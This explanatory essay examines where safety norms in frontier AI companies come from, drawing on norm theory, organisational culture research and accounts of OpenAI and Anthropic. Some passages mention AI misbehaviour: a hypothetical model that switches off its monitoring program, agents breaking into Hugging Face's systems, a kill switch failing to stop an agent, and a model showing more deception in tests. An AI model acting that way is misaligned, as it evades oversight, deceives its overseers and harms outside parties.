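# Where safety norms in AI companies come from: employer culture, internal groups and outside professional communities

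## What a safety norm is and where AI staff could get one

Frontier AI companies, like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their staff follow many safety practices that no law requires, such as rerunning a test that gave an odd answer, telling a colleague about it, or asking to delay a release. Legislators have begun to write some safety practices into law. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices correspond to new requirements in California and the European Union, and added that some of its internal practices go further than the law.

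Staff may pick up those further practices from their employer, from their own team or occupation inside the company, or from professional communities outside it. The company may also hire people who already follow them. Academic studies from inside the frontier companies are scarce, so much of the evidence comes from other technology firms and other industries.

### Norms as expectations

A safety norm is a shared expectation in a group about what its members should do to prevent harm, which the members back with approval or disapproval. The idea rests on the work of the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006), she defines a social norm by what people believe about each other. A rule R is a social norm in a population P, for situations of type S, if enough members of P meet two conditions:

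1. They know that R exists and that it applies to situations of type S.
2. They prefer to follow R in those situations, provided they believe (a) that enough others in P follow it and (b) that enough others in P expect them to follow it.

Bicchieri calls (a) an empirical expectation and (b) a normative one. For some people, (b) is enough to make them conform, because they accept their colleagues' expectation as legitimate. Others conform only if they also think that colleagues might reward or punish them. At work the punishment is mostly informal. Bicchieri (2014) mentions blacklisting and negative gossip in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*.

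Norms of this kind matter where private interest and the common good conflict. Bicchieri illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose two engineers test parts of the same model, and cooperating means reporting every odd result, which takes time and loses some goodwill. An engineer who cares only about her own payoff keeps quiet whatever her colleague does, because she gets 4 instead of 3 if the colleague reports and 1 instead of 0 if the colleague doesn't.

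A norm follower ranks the outcomes differently. She most prefers that both report, then that neither does, then that only her colleague does, and last that only she does. She therefore reports if she expects her colleague to report, and keeps quiet otherwise. Two people with these preferences can end up both reporting or both keeping quiet, depending on what each expects of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* explains that philosophers in this tradition treat norms as equilibria that self-fulfilling expectations hold in place.

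A norm can therefore exist in a group that does not currently follow it. For example, enough people may be willing to report if they think others do, but they don't think others do. People can also avoid the situation in which a norm applies. Bicchieri's example is the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who, as the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described them, mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would have to repay. A test team could similarly schedule no tests in the last week before a release, so that there would be no late results and no one would break the norm about them.

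Lawless, in *Social Norms and Social Practices*, objects that Bicchieri's definition builds norms out of individuals' attitudes and preferences, when people form many of those attitudes within existing social relationships. Kelly and Davis (2017), in *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology*, prefer to start from the evolved psychological mechanisms people use to acquire norms and pass them on. Bicchieri presents the definition as a rational reconstruction and does not claim that people deliberate this way. The definition's advantage for studying a company is that a researcher can ask staff what they expect of each other and check whether behaviour changes when those expectations do.

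### Written rules, habits and private convictions

A written rule has an author, a text and formal consequences. Under the April 2025 text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. This rule binds staff whether or not their colleagues care about it. The company can also decide to change the text. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was redrafting the framework.

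Rules and norms about the same conduct can conflict. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that they had acted "within the working norms of the time". OpenAI replied that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Both statements could be true if colleagues had come to accept freer contact with outside organisations than the policy allowed. But OpenAI also said that its investigation had found a breach beyond what the letter describes, and the researchers dispute the company's account, so it is unclear whether a norm and a rule conflicted in this case.

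A habit does not depend on what other people do. An engineer might save a full log of every test run because she once lost a week's work. Her logs may be very useful for safety, but she would keep saving them even if all her colleagues stopped.

A private conviction also doesn't depend on what other people do. A researcher who thinks it plainly wrong to release a model whose behaviour nobody can explain may object even if no one else does. Bicchieri suggests telling social norms from moral rules by which excuses people accept. "Nobody else does it" is a reasonable excuse for ignoring a social norm but a poor one for breaking a moral rule. Two engineers can do the same thing, one because of a social norm and the other out of conviction.

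So it is useful to ask staff whether they would still follow a practice if most of the people who matter to them stopped. *Diagnosing Norms*, the first chapter of Bicchieri's later book *Norms in the Wild*, recommends this kind of hypothetical question as a rougher substitute for an experiment. It calls the people who matter the reference network, meaning those whose conduct and approval a person takes into account in a particular decision. They need not be nearby, and a person can be wrong about them. Bicchieri mentions the gangsters in the television series *The Sopranos*, who copied what they thought were Italian ways and later found that Italians no longer lived that way.

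Asking staff only what they approve of is much less informative than asking what they think their colleagues approve of. Bicchieri cites many psychological studies in which general attitudes predict behaviour weakly or not at all. People's beliefs about what their group approves of predict it better.

### Who works in a frontier AI company and what they decide

Job titles differ between companies, but the work divides roughly like this:

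- Researchers design and train models and write up methods and results.
- Engineers build the systems that train, test and run the models, and are often the first to see something odd.
- Safety staff test models for dangerous abilities and work on making them follow human intentions.
- Security staff protect the models and the company's internal systems from theft and intrusion.
- Policy staff deal with governments and help to draft the company's public commitments.
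- Product staff decide what customers get and when.

Some companies split the safety work further. OpenAI (2025) described platform safety teams that write the usage rules, watch how models behave once customers are using them, act against misuse and report what they learn to the teams upstream.

The safety decisions these people make are mostly about what to test, whom to tell, whether to delay, what to publish and whether to object. Almost anyone can run another test, tell someone or object, but very few can delay a release. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company, which reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership can accept or reject that advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI also commits to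 publishing its findings with each frontier release, which gives a wider group some say over what outsiders learn.

Anthropic has made more written commitments about staff who object. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its promise of a process for staff to report possible breaches of its safety policy anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also promised to protect those who report from retaliation, and to provide a way for reports about the officer's own conduct to reach the board. The review gave the company 90% for its commitments on speaking up and 50% for its commitments on risk culture more broadly. These scores apply to a written policy that Anthropic has since rewritten, and they don't measure how often anyone has used the reporting process.

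### The late test result

Suppose an engineer is reviewing safety test results two days before a release. In a handful of runs, the model switched off a monitoring program that it had not been instructed to touch. She cannot explain the behaviour, and it does not recur when she reruns the test. Does she report it, and to whom? Can she delay the release?

Written rules only partly help her. A channel like Anthropic's takes reports of noncompliance, but an unexplained result breaks no policy. Under an arrangement like OpenAI's, she cannot hold the release herself, but she has two days to try to get the result to the people who advise those who can.

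Which norm an employee applies to a test result depends on what she thinks the result shows. Bicchieri argues that people rarely weigh up a norm from scratch. They match the situation to ones they remember, and the match brings a rule to mind. If the result looks like last month's software glitch, she may recall a rule against holding up forty colleagues over noise, whereas if it looks like an early sign of a model evading oversight, the rule is to tell someone immediately.

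Suppose she reports it to the head of testing and asks for the release to wait. There are at least four explanations.

Her employer may have taught her to do this. If so, her behaviour comes from the organisational culture, the assumptions and habits that members of a company share and teach to newcomers. She has seen a release delayed for a smaller reason, and nobody suffered for raising it. In that case, an engineer in any other department would have done the same.

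The norm may instead belong to her own group. The testers expect each other to follow it and would think less of her if she didn't. The product team doesn't share that expectation and is annoyed when she follows the norm.

An employee's reference network may lie entirely outside the company, in an occupational community (people who do the same work and share standards across employers) or among researchers who worry about severe risks from AI. She imagines having to explain to them why she stayed silent. Such contact is a current source of dispute in AI companies. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired, says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising safety concerns. Outsiders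 can also work inside a company. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026, and that one of them, Apollo Research, was to place six people inside the company for four months. Engineers who have lunch with these assessors may start to care what assessors think.

The last possibility is that she was like this before she arrived, and either the company picked her for it or she picked the company for it. Careers in the field make this plausible. By their own account, before they took jobs at OpenAI, Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research. They had begun a joint position paper on monitoring the reasoning of AI models before any of them started those jobs. But Wang had also been an intern at OpenAI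 in 2019, so even in her case it is hard to say whether she held her views before she first worked there.

### Selection and socialisation

A group's members may share a norm because people who already held it joined or stayed, which is selection, or because they learned it in the group, which is socialisation. The two can produce the same behaviour at any given time. They can also work together, as when a company hires people who tend to be cautious and then teaches them how it expects them to act on that caution.

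If selection brings in people with strong private convictions, they may each report odd results for their own reasons, just as people each put up an umbrella when it rains. Their shared behavior may not be a norm in Bicchieri's sense, though it will look like a very strong one. It will also be unusually hard to change, because nobody is waiting to see what the others do.

Socialisation may not instil norms very deeply. The sociologist Talcott Parsons held that people absorb their society's norms into lasting dispositions. Bicchieri replies that norms fixed so firmly should be slow to change, but norms about smoking and sex changed fast. In her view, people mostly learn default rules, which they apply without much thought until following them becomes too burdensome. An engineer who learned to report problems as a default rule might stop after one bad experience with a product manager.

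The explanations matter because they lead to different forecasts. The table shows what each would imply for the engineer's practice, other things being equal. These forecasts are deduced from the definitions, and real cases will involve a mix of explanations.

| Source of the practice | Leadership changes | The company grows fast | She moves to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | At risk, since new leaders can change what the company rewards | Lasts if newcomers learn it as fast as they arrive | Fades if the rival's staff expect otherwise |
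| Internal group | Lasts while the group stays together | Lasts in the group, but covers a smaller share of staff | Fades unless colleagues move with her |
| Outside community | Lasts, though following it may cost her more | Depends on how many recruits belong to the community | Goes with her |
| Selection before hiring | Lasts until the company hires differently or people leave | Weakens if the company recruits from a wider pool | Goes with her |

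Growth can undo a norm even if no one changes their mind about safety. In Bicchieri's account, people have different thresholds for how many others must conform before they will. Suppose a company doubles in size within a year, so that half the staff have never seen a release wait for a test. Some of the new staff doubt that their colleagues report late results, so they don't report them either. The longer-serving staff with the highest thresholds then stop reporting, which leads a few more to stop.

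Reorganisation raises the same issue on a smaller scale. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If a company did break up such a team, engineers who had reported odd results because those colleagues expected it would lose that reason to report them, even if the written policy stayed the same.

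## How a company's culture shapes safety work

An engineer who gets an odd test result may report it because her employer taught her to. The most widely used account of how companies teach such things comes from *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (1985) by Edgar Schein, a social psychologist who advised companies for decades. In his account, a group tries out solutions to its problems. The solutions that keep working become assumptions, which the group teaches to new members as the correct way to think about such problems.

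Schein divided culture into three levels:

- Artefacts are what a visitor can see and hear, such as offices, meetings, software and published documents.
- Stated values are what members say they believe in and aim for.
- Underlying assumptions are beliefs so settled that members rarely mention them, and are puzzled when someone acts on different ones.

Artefacts are easy to observe but hard to interpret. *Reflections on OpenAI*, a former employee's memoir, describes a company that ran entirely on the messaging service Slack. The author received about ten emails in total. Our engineer could post her result to a large Slack channel within a minute, but it could scroll out of sight within an hour. So the use of Slack alone doesn't show whether the company is good at hearing about problems.

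*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Meta's chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News", which may suggest that bad news was unwelcome but could also have been a joke. The paper also cites more informative evidence from Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, who testified that the company ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram's effects on teenage girls.

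One of OpenAI's stated values is "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, learning from how people use it, and improving the safeguards. In a 2025 statement quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company explained that it used to picture artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks) as arriving in one sudden jump. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

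This reasoning depends on the assumption that failures will be small enough to notice and repair. Other companies have made the same assumption. NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes a Microsoft vice president who argued in 2023 that nobody can build the perfect product in a lab, so companies have to test their products with people.

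A company's culture may also include an assumption about who has the burden of proof when a release is in doubt. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the 2025 statement nudged the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Our engineer has a handful of unexplained test runs and no proof of anything. Her case for delay is weak if her colleagues assume that a release goes ahead until someone shows it is dangerous, but strong if they assume that it waits until someone explains the result.

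### Safety culture and safety climate

Safety culture is the part of an organisation's culture that governs how people notice, discuss and act on hazards. The term spread after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, when nuclear experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency used it to explain what had gone wrong. Safety climate is a narrower term for what employees report, usually in a survey, about safety's priority at their workplace.

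Dov Zohar developed an early climate survey in *Safety Climate in Industrial Organizations* (1980). He gave a 40-item questionnaire to workers at 20 industrial organisations in Israel, and found that inspectors tended to judge safety programmes more effective at organisations with higher scores. Workers' beliefs about management's attitude to safety were one of the two most important parts of the score.

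A survey like this costs much less than months of observation, but a company can score well even when its staff share a dangerous assumption. Suppose everyone at an AI company believes that any harm from a release can be repaired afterwards. They might all sincerely answer that management puts safety first, because management repairs harm quickly. A company whose staff have stricter standards could get a worse score for the same conduct.

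### How newcomers learn what is expected

Schein thought that employees learn a culture mainly from what leaders pay attention to and measure, how they react to a crisis, what they spend money on, and whom they hire, reward and dismiss. Formal statements, procedures and stories help only if they match what leaders do; otherwise, employees go by what leaders do. A new engineer may therefore learn less from reading the written safety policy than from the first delayed launch she experiences.

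**The founders' purpose.** Founders' reasons for starting a company matter more than anyone else's because founders choose its first problems and first employees. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it had a safety team before it had a product. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), several former employees said the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the two companies' chief executives.

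A company's founding purpose may not last. According to Tech Brew's summary, the *New Yorker* used hundreds of pages of internal documents to argue that OpenAI had abandoned its safety-first mission as it grew. Over 200 of those pages are notes that Amodei took while he worked there, so part of the evidence comes from someone who now runs a competitor.

Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, the network of researchers, funders and non-profits concerned with severe risks from advanced AI. If the company later hires from a wider pool, it has to teach the safety norms that its early recruits already held, and the people teaching them may be fairly new themselves. A company's reputation can make the share of safety-minded staff rise or fall faster. Kroll and colleagues point out that leading AI experts can choose their employers, and do move depending on whether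 they think a firm is serious about safety.

**What leaders reward and ask about.** If a manager asks about the launch date every week but about test results only when they might delay it, staff will conclude that the launch matters more. According to *Reflections on OpenAI*, the company historically promoted leaders mainly for having good ideas and carrying them out. Those ideas could be about safety, but someone who spends the year finding good reasons to delay launches may have fewer completed projects to support a promotion.

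Leaders' casual remarks also affect safety work. Altman told the *New Yorker* in an interview that his "vibes" did not fit much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. An employee who reads this can't tell whether he dislikes a certain style of argument or the delays that safety researchers request, and may decide not to find out.

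**Who may stop a release.** A culture can make it acceptable for a junior employee to overrule a senior one when safety requires it. Kroll and colleagues argue that such a decision will hold only if the organisation has already agreed to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger one. Otherwise people have to argue the matter again before each launch.

Leaders can also weaken a formal check by going around it. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an *Atlantic* article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees. Before OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in 2023, it found that he "had not been forthcoming" about several matters, including a breach of the Deployment Safety Board's protocols. Staff who hear about such a breach learn that at least some people can bypass the protocols.

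In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared malicious uses. A newcomer could hear this as a story about a company that was willing to wait when it was unsure. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI cited the episode as an example of caution disproportionate to the system's apparent power, and Brundage accused the company of rewriting its history. Although GPT-2 is old and now very weak, new employees could draw opposite lessons about how to handle an unexplained test result, depending on which version of the story they hear.

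### Commitment through identity

Employees can learn what a company expects without caring about it. Gideon Kunda's *Engineering Culture* (1992) describes how a large American computer company, which he called "Tech", tried to make its employees care. He spent about a year in the 1980s observing its engineering division.

Managers at Tech gave engineers a lot of freedom. One of them explained to Kunda that you couldn't make engineers do anything, so they had to want to. The company therefore relied on what Kunda calls normative control, directing people's work by shaping their thoughts and feelings about it. New employees attended workshops about the culture. Executives gave speeches about what made Tech different, and the company circulated the speeches in newsletters and videos. In meetings, engineers showed their commitment and watched others show theirs. Many came to treat the company's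 success as their own, and some worked until they burned out.

Engineers also made fun of the slogans and talked about "the culture" as something management produced, often while still doing what was expected of them. Kunda describes people who alternated between embracing the role of a Tech employee and keeping some distance from it.

Kunda's study of one company some forty years ago was not about safety, but it suggests that identity could make a safety norm much stronger. An engineer who thinks of herself as someone who works at the careful company would be embarrassed to keep quiet about a strange result, even if nobody found out. Leaders at Anthropic encourage staff to see the company as different. Nolan reports that on the day of its stock market launch in November 2026, its president, Daniela Amodei, told the audience that Anthropic was unusual, largely because of its "safety-first"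 culture.

The same identity could also make problems harder to see. An engineer who is proud that their company is the careful one has a reason to dismiss evidence that it is being careless. Tech's engineers could act more committed than they felt, so hearing everyone at an AI company talk warmly about safety does not show that they would all delay a launch for it.

### OpenAI and the culture of speed

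On 3 October 2026, *The Atlantic* published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay by David Robinson. He had spent three and a half years at the company, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. He had therefore helped write some of OpenAI's stated values, and his complaint was about the assumptions behind them.

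OpenAI succeeded by iterative deployment, or trial and error, which David Robinson, a former safety lead there, said in an interview had worked well for chatbots (WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). He thinks this success left people extremely confident that they could solve problems as they came up. But he argues that a company that works this way will fail from time to time, and that the failures get worse as its models get more capable, especially now that AI agents take actions in the world. He pointed to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he also cited a more recent case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

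This is very close to what Schein would predict. A group struggles to give up an assumption it learned through success when conditions change, because its members have years of evidence that the assumption works. This also explains why Robinson could criticise the culture without criticising the people. *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* quotes him describing his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices".

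Robinson wants AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slow planning and layers of redundancy. In the radio interview, he gave the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. Aviation has enough backups that one such mistake doesn't cause a disaster, and he thinks AI companies don't yet have comparable protections. The essay also calls for companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields, and for new science to ensure that more capable models will behave safely when nobody is watching.

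OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* gives a longer version of the reply, in which a spokesperson said the company was also strengthening security in its testing environments, working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring.

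OpenAI had some recent evidence in its favor. On 28 September, five days before the essay appeared, it cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing. Its head of safety systems said the model had done poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as people intend, and had shown more deception. The cancellation showed that OpenAI could stop a launch, but it came after months of public incidents, so Robinson could answer that the company had once again tightened its safeguards after things went wrong. A better test of whether the underlying assumption had changed would be whether OpenAI held back a model in a year without such incidents.

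Robinson's essay deserves some weight because he saw 12 launches up close and put his name to his claims. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported a similar complaint earlier from Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work. But people who quit over safety are more likely than their colleagues to think the culture is broken, and neither man's account shows how many of those who stayed agree. Robinson also hired a public relations firm, although he says the decision to speak was his alone.

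Showing that the culture caused the incidents is harder still. Anthropic, which has a very different reputation, has also faced scrutiny after safety controls failed or experimental systems behaved unexpectedly. The incidents might have more to do with the difficulty of containing capable agents than with anything particular to OpenAI, or the two companies' cultures may be more alike than their reputations. Robinson also extended much of his criticism to the whole industry.

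### Anthropic and the problem of growth

Anthropic's founders deliberately built its culture around safety, and the worry there is about keeping it. By November 2026 the company had more than 5,000 employees and had just sold shares to the public. Its market value was about $1.76 trillion after the first day of trading and later fell towards $1 trillion. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep that culture as it grew. Some also doubted that the culture could last in a public company.

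An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had tried to create a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety, and that it remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. The spokesperson restated the company's values but did not say whether a new engineer on a product team absorbs them.

At least three explanations fit what the insiders said. The culture may have become diluted because the company hired people faster than it could teach them. If so, newer employees should behave differently from early ones, even under the same manager. Alternatively, leaders may have changed what they reward, perhaps because of investors, in which case long-serving employees should be changing their behaviour too. Or the company may be about as careful as before, and early employees miss a time when they knew everyone and agreed with most of them. Five people's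 impressions can't distinguish between these explanations, but comparing how newer and longer-serving staff handle similar test results would help.

Some evidence suggests that the difficulty began before the share sale. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, where he led safeguards research, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (Entrepreneur, *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*). He did not say which values or actions he meant.

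Anthropic's share prospectus, which warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI, is another cultural artefact that is hard to interpret. Few companies would include such a warning unless their leaders took the risk seriously, but companies also list risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Both cases rely heavily on former insiders, and the sources for Anthropic's internal struggle are unnamed. The cases can suggest what might be happening inside the two companies, but they can't show how common it is.

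### Can leaders install a safety culture?

Many executives talk about culture as something they make. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that part of his career has been helping to build and shape cultures that can deliver great results. If leaders can build a culture that favors speed or creativity, they could presumably build one that favors safety.

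In *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023), David Manheim argues that AI companies should try to build a safety culture, mainly because other safety measures depend on it. Audits and standards help people who care about safety to act on it, but they turn into box-ticking where people don't care, as when car makers cheated on emissions tests. He also thinks that norms about trying to be safe can transform an industry, partly because they make bad actors easier to notice.

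Manheim doesn't think building a safety culture in AI companies will be easy. Safety cultures usually rest on agreement about the risks, and AI researchers don't agree. People take hazards more seriously when they meet them often or might be hurt themselves, but many AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on others. Pilots and nurses use checklists and drills to keep up good habits around familiar dangers, but few such routines exist for dangers nobody has met yet. AI companies have also inherited habits of openness from academia and of speed from start-ups. He suggests hiring people who care about safety, getting real commitment from leaders, and using audits and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) to keep attention on risks that staff rarely encounter.

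Kroll and colleagues argue that safety culture grows out of an organisation's history, incentives and distribution of power, and that a company can't deploy it like a piece of equipment. Culture affects which safety actions people think of and regard as legitimate, but people still have to carry them out. For example, a company can easily appoint someone to raise objections, but the experiments cited in the paper found that a devil's advocate has limited effect when colleagues know that the dissent is only a procedure. A critic also needs information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

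The sociologist Susan Silbey warns against treating culture like an operating system that engineers can install. In *Taming Prometheus* (2009), she reviewed research on safety culture and found three main conceptions of it. Some researchers treat it as a set of attitudes that cause safe or unsafe behaviour, and others as something an organisation can engineer. Silbey prefers the third conception, in which culture emerges from what people do together, in ways that nobody fully controls. She objects that the other two leave out conflict, unequal power and the different legitimate interests of people in an organisation. A company that blames an accident on poor safety culture may retrain its junior staff while the executives who set the deadlines carry on as before.

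Manheim and his critics agree on a lot. He accepts that cultures are hard to change, and they accept that culture matters and that some team training substantially improves safety. They differ on what to do first. Manheim would start by getting people to care, while Kroll and colleagues put more weight on who has authority and what the company has committed itself to in advance.

Experiments in other industries suggest that leaders can improve at least some aspects of safety. In *Modifying Supervisory Practices to Improve Subunit Safety* (2002), Zohar gave industrial supervisors weekly feedback on how often they talked to their workers about safety, and shared it with their managers. Those supervisors began talking about safety more often, while supervisors in control groups did not. Minor injuries fell, more workers wore earplugs, and safety climate scores improved. This is good evidence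 that leaders' attention matters, but the hazards were familiar and the results were quick to count, so behaviour was much easier to change than it would be in an AI company worried about rare or unprecedented failures.

The best example from the technology industry is the "error budget", a limit on how long a service may fail. Large internet companies employ site reliability engineers to keep their services running, and many use such a budget. If a company promises that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, its budget for a 30-day month is about 43 minutes of failure. Product teams can launch new features while some of the budget remains. Once they have used it up, launches wait until the service is reliable again, so engineers don't have to argue the same point before every launch. Leaders can often overrule this, but Kroll and colleagues explain that site reliability engineering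 deliberately makes overruling difficult and requires a written review afterwards.

Leaders can change what staff expect of each other by introducing a rule. Kroll and colleagues think the rule works because leaders agreed in advance to value a long-term reputation for reliability over the pressure to ship. Outages also lose the company money and customers almost immediately. A company has less reason to commit to such a rule if a model causes harm years later or harms people who never bought it. Kroll and colleagues argue that in those cases the pressure has to come from outside, for example from regulators. Robinson, who had tried working from the inside, also concluded that stronger incentives would have to come from outside the companies.

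An AI company could still copy part of the method by deciding now to delay a release if a model switches off a monitoring program and nobody can explain why. Odd behaviours are harder to count than minutes of downtime, so the company would have to settle in advance what qualifies as an explanation and who judges it. Our engineer could then cite an agreed rule instead of relying on her own worry. She and her colleagues would learn how seriously to take the rule the first time it delayed a launch.

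## Why practice departs from stated policy

A company can have a rule that unexplained test results delay a release, and still release on time even when a test result is unexplained. Staff may ignore the rule, or follow it so mechanically that it doesn't reduce the danger. They may also see so many unexplained results that they no longer think of them as a reason to wait.

Sociologists have two concepts for the ways practice departs from policy. Decoupling is a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policy and its daily practice, or between its practice and the intended result. In normalisation of deviance, people come to see departures from a standard as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong.

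Either process would make a company's written policies a poor guide to its safety norms. Most research on decoupling in AI is about responsible AI, meaning company work on the fairness, transparency and privacy of AI products and on related harms. It rarely covers frontier AI companies or catastrophic risks, so it can only suggest what to look for in those cases.

### Two forms of decoupling

The idea goes back to Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), which argues that organisations often adopt departments, policies and procedures because society expects a proper organisation to have them. Meyer and Rowan call these expectations myths. An organisation that meets them gains legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival, even if the new structures don't help it do its work. Strictly enforcing the new policies and procedures could disrupt that work, so organisations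 keep their formal structure separate from what they do day to day.

In schools, for example, a head teacher who announces a new teaching method is rarely in the classroom to see whether anyone uses it. Even if teachers do use it, the school may pay little attention to exam results, so nobody finds out whether it works.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) explains Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell's (2012) distinction between two ways a policy can fail. In policy–practice decoupling, people don't follow the policy. In means–ends decoupling, they follow it, but it has little connection to the result it was meant to achieve.

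In one example of policy–practice decoupling, a director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never felt the need to consult the company's fairness team. He said that small teams couldn't audit every product, that each team had its own standards, and that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed. But academics had repeatedly criticised the company, including his part of the business, for racial bias in its algorithms.

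*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study that illustrates means–ends decoupling. Many practitioners in the study ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then used selected measures to claim that a model was fair. A policy requiring fairness tests would not have prevented this, because the practitioners did run such tests.

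Bromley and Powell thought means–ends decoupling was becoming more common. When outsiders demand transparency, a company that ignores its own policy looks dishonest, so it has a strong reason to carry the policy out. It has less reason to check whether the policy works. They expected this decoupling where results are hard to measure, where some employees champion an outside cause, and where an organisation faces conflicting demands.

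Frontier AI companies seem to meet all three conditions. For instance, OpenAI has promised to publish its safety findings, so outsiders can see whether it reported a particular test, but they will find it much harder to judge whether that test would have caught the failure that matters. The engineer's company could run every test on its list, file a complete report and still leave out her odd result, because the list has no item for a model that switches off its monitoring.

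### Staff who have to persuade

Ali and colleagues studied how companies put their published AI principles into practice. They approached more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of them current or former responsible AI staff at technology companies. They also spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics.

Many people declined to take part, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who agreed may have been more frustrated than their colleagues, or freer to talk. The observation took place at AI ethics events, not inside product teams, so the evidence about daily work comes from what interviewees said.

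Most of them said their colleagues were friendly and willing to help. But leaders had given them little authority or money, so they had to rely on persuasion. Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs", people who try to establish a new practice in an organisation without the power to require it. The researchers found three main barriers.

The first was the product launch. Product managers controlled the schedule and much of the budget, and they resisted anything that might delay it. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model, when changes were expensive and the deadline was close. Interviewees said reviews went much better at the design stage, when a suggestion could still change the product's direction.

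Metrics were another barrier. Companies set numerical goals for measures such as revenue or monthly users, and promotions depended on meeting them. Ethics staff had no comparable number. When they recommended a fairness tool, engineers asked what score they needed to reach, and the staff often had no good answer. One intern worked on whether to slow down parts of a platform to reduce harm. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the platform alone than by slowing it down, and he never saw anyone produce evidence that strong.

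Finally, companies kept reorganising. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Each reorganisation scattered the people who knew what a team had already tried and broke up relationships that ethics staff had spent months building. These losses matter more to staff who have to persuade colleagues than to staff who can cite a rule.

These barriers left individuals to bear the risk of objecting. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to be the one to find a serious problem close to a launch. He would then have had to tell a team to cancel the launch, but he lacked the seniority to make that decision and would have had no protection if he became a whistleblower. Several interviewees said the pressure was worse for people from marginalised backgrounds, who were often the most committed to the work. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist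 whose departure from Google made headlines.

People found ways around the barriers. One interviewee almost never said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and offered to help them make a better product instead. Another found out which team member had the most influence and made sure that person was in the room. These tactics sometimes worked, but whether a problem got fixed depended on who happened to raise it and with whom.

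Product staff at these companies approved of fairness, but it was not much of a norm in Bicchieri's sense. They didn't expect each other to delay a launch for it, and wouldn't have thought less of a colleague who refused to.

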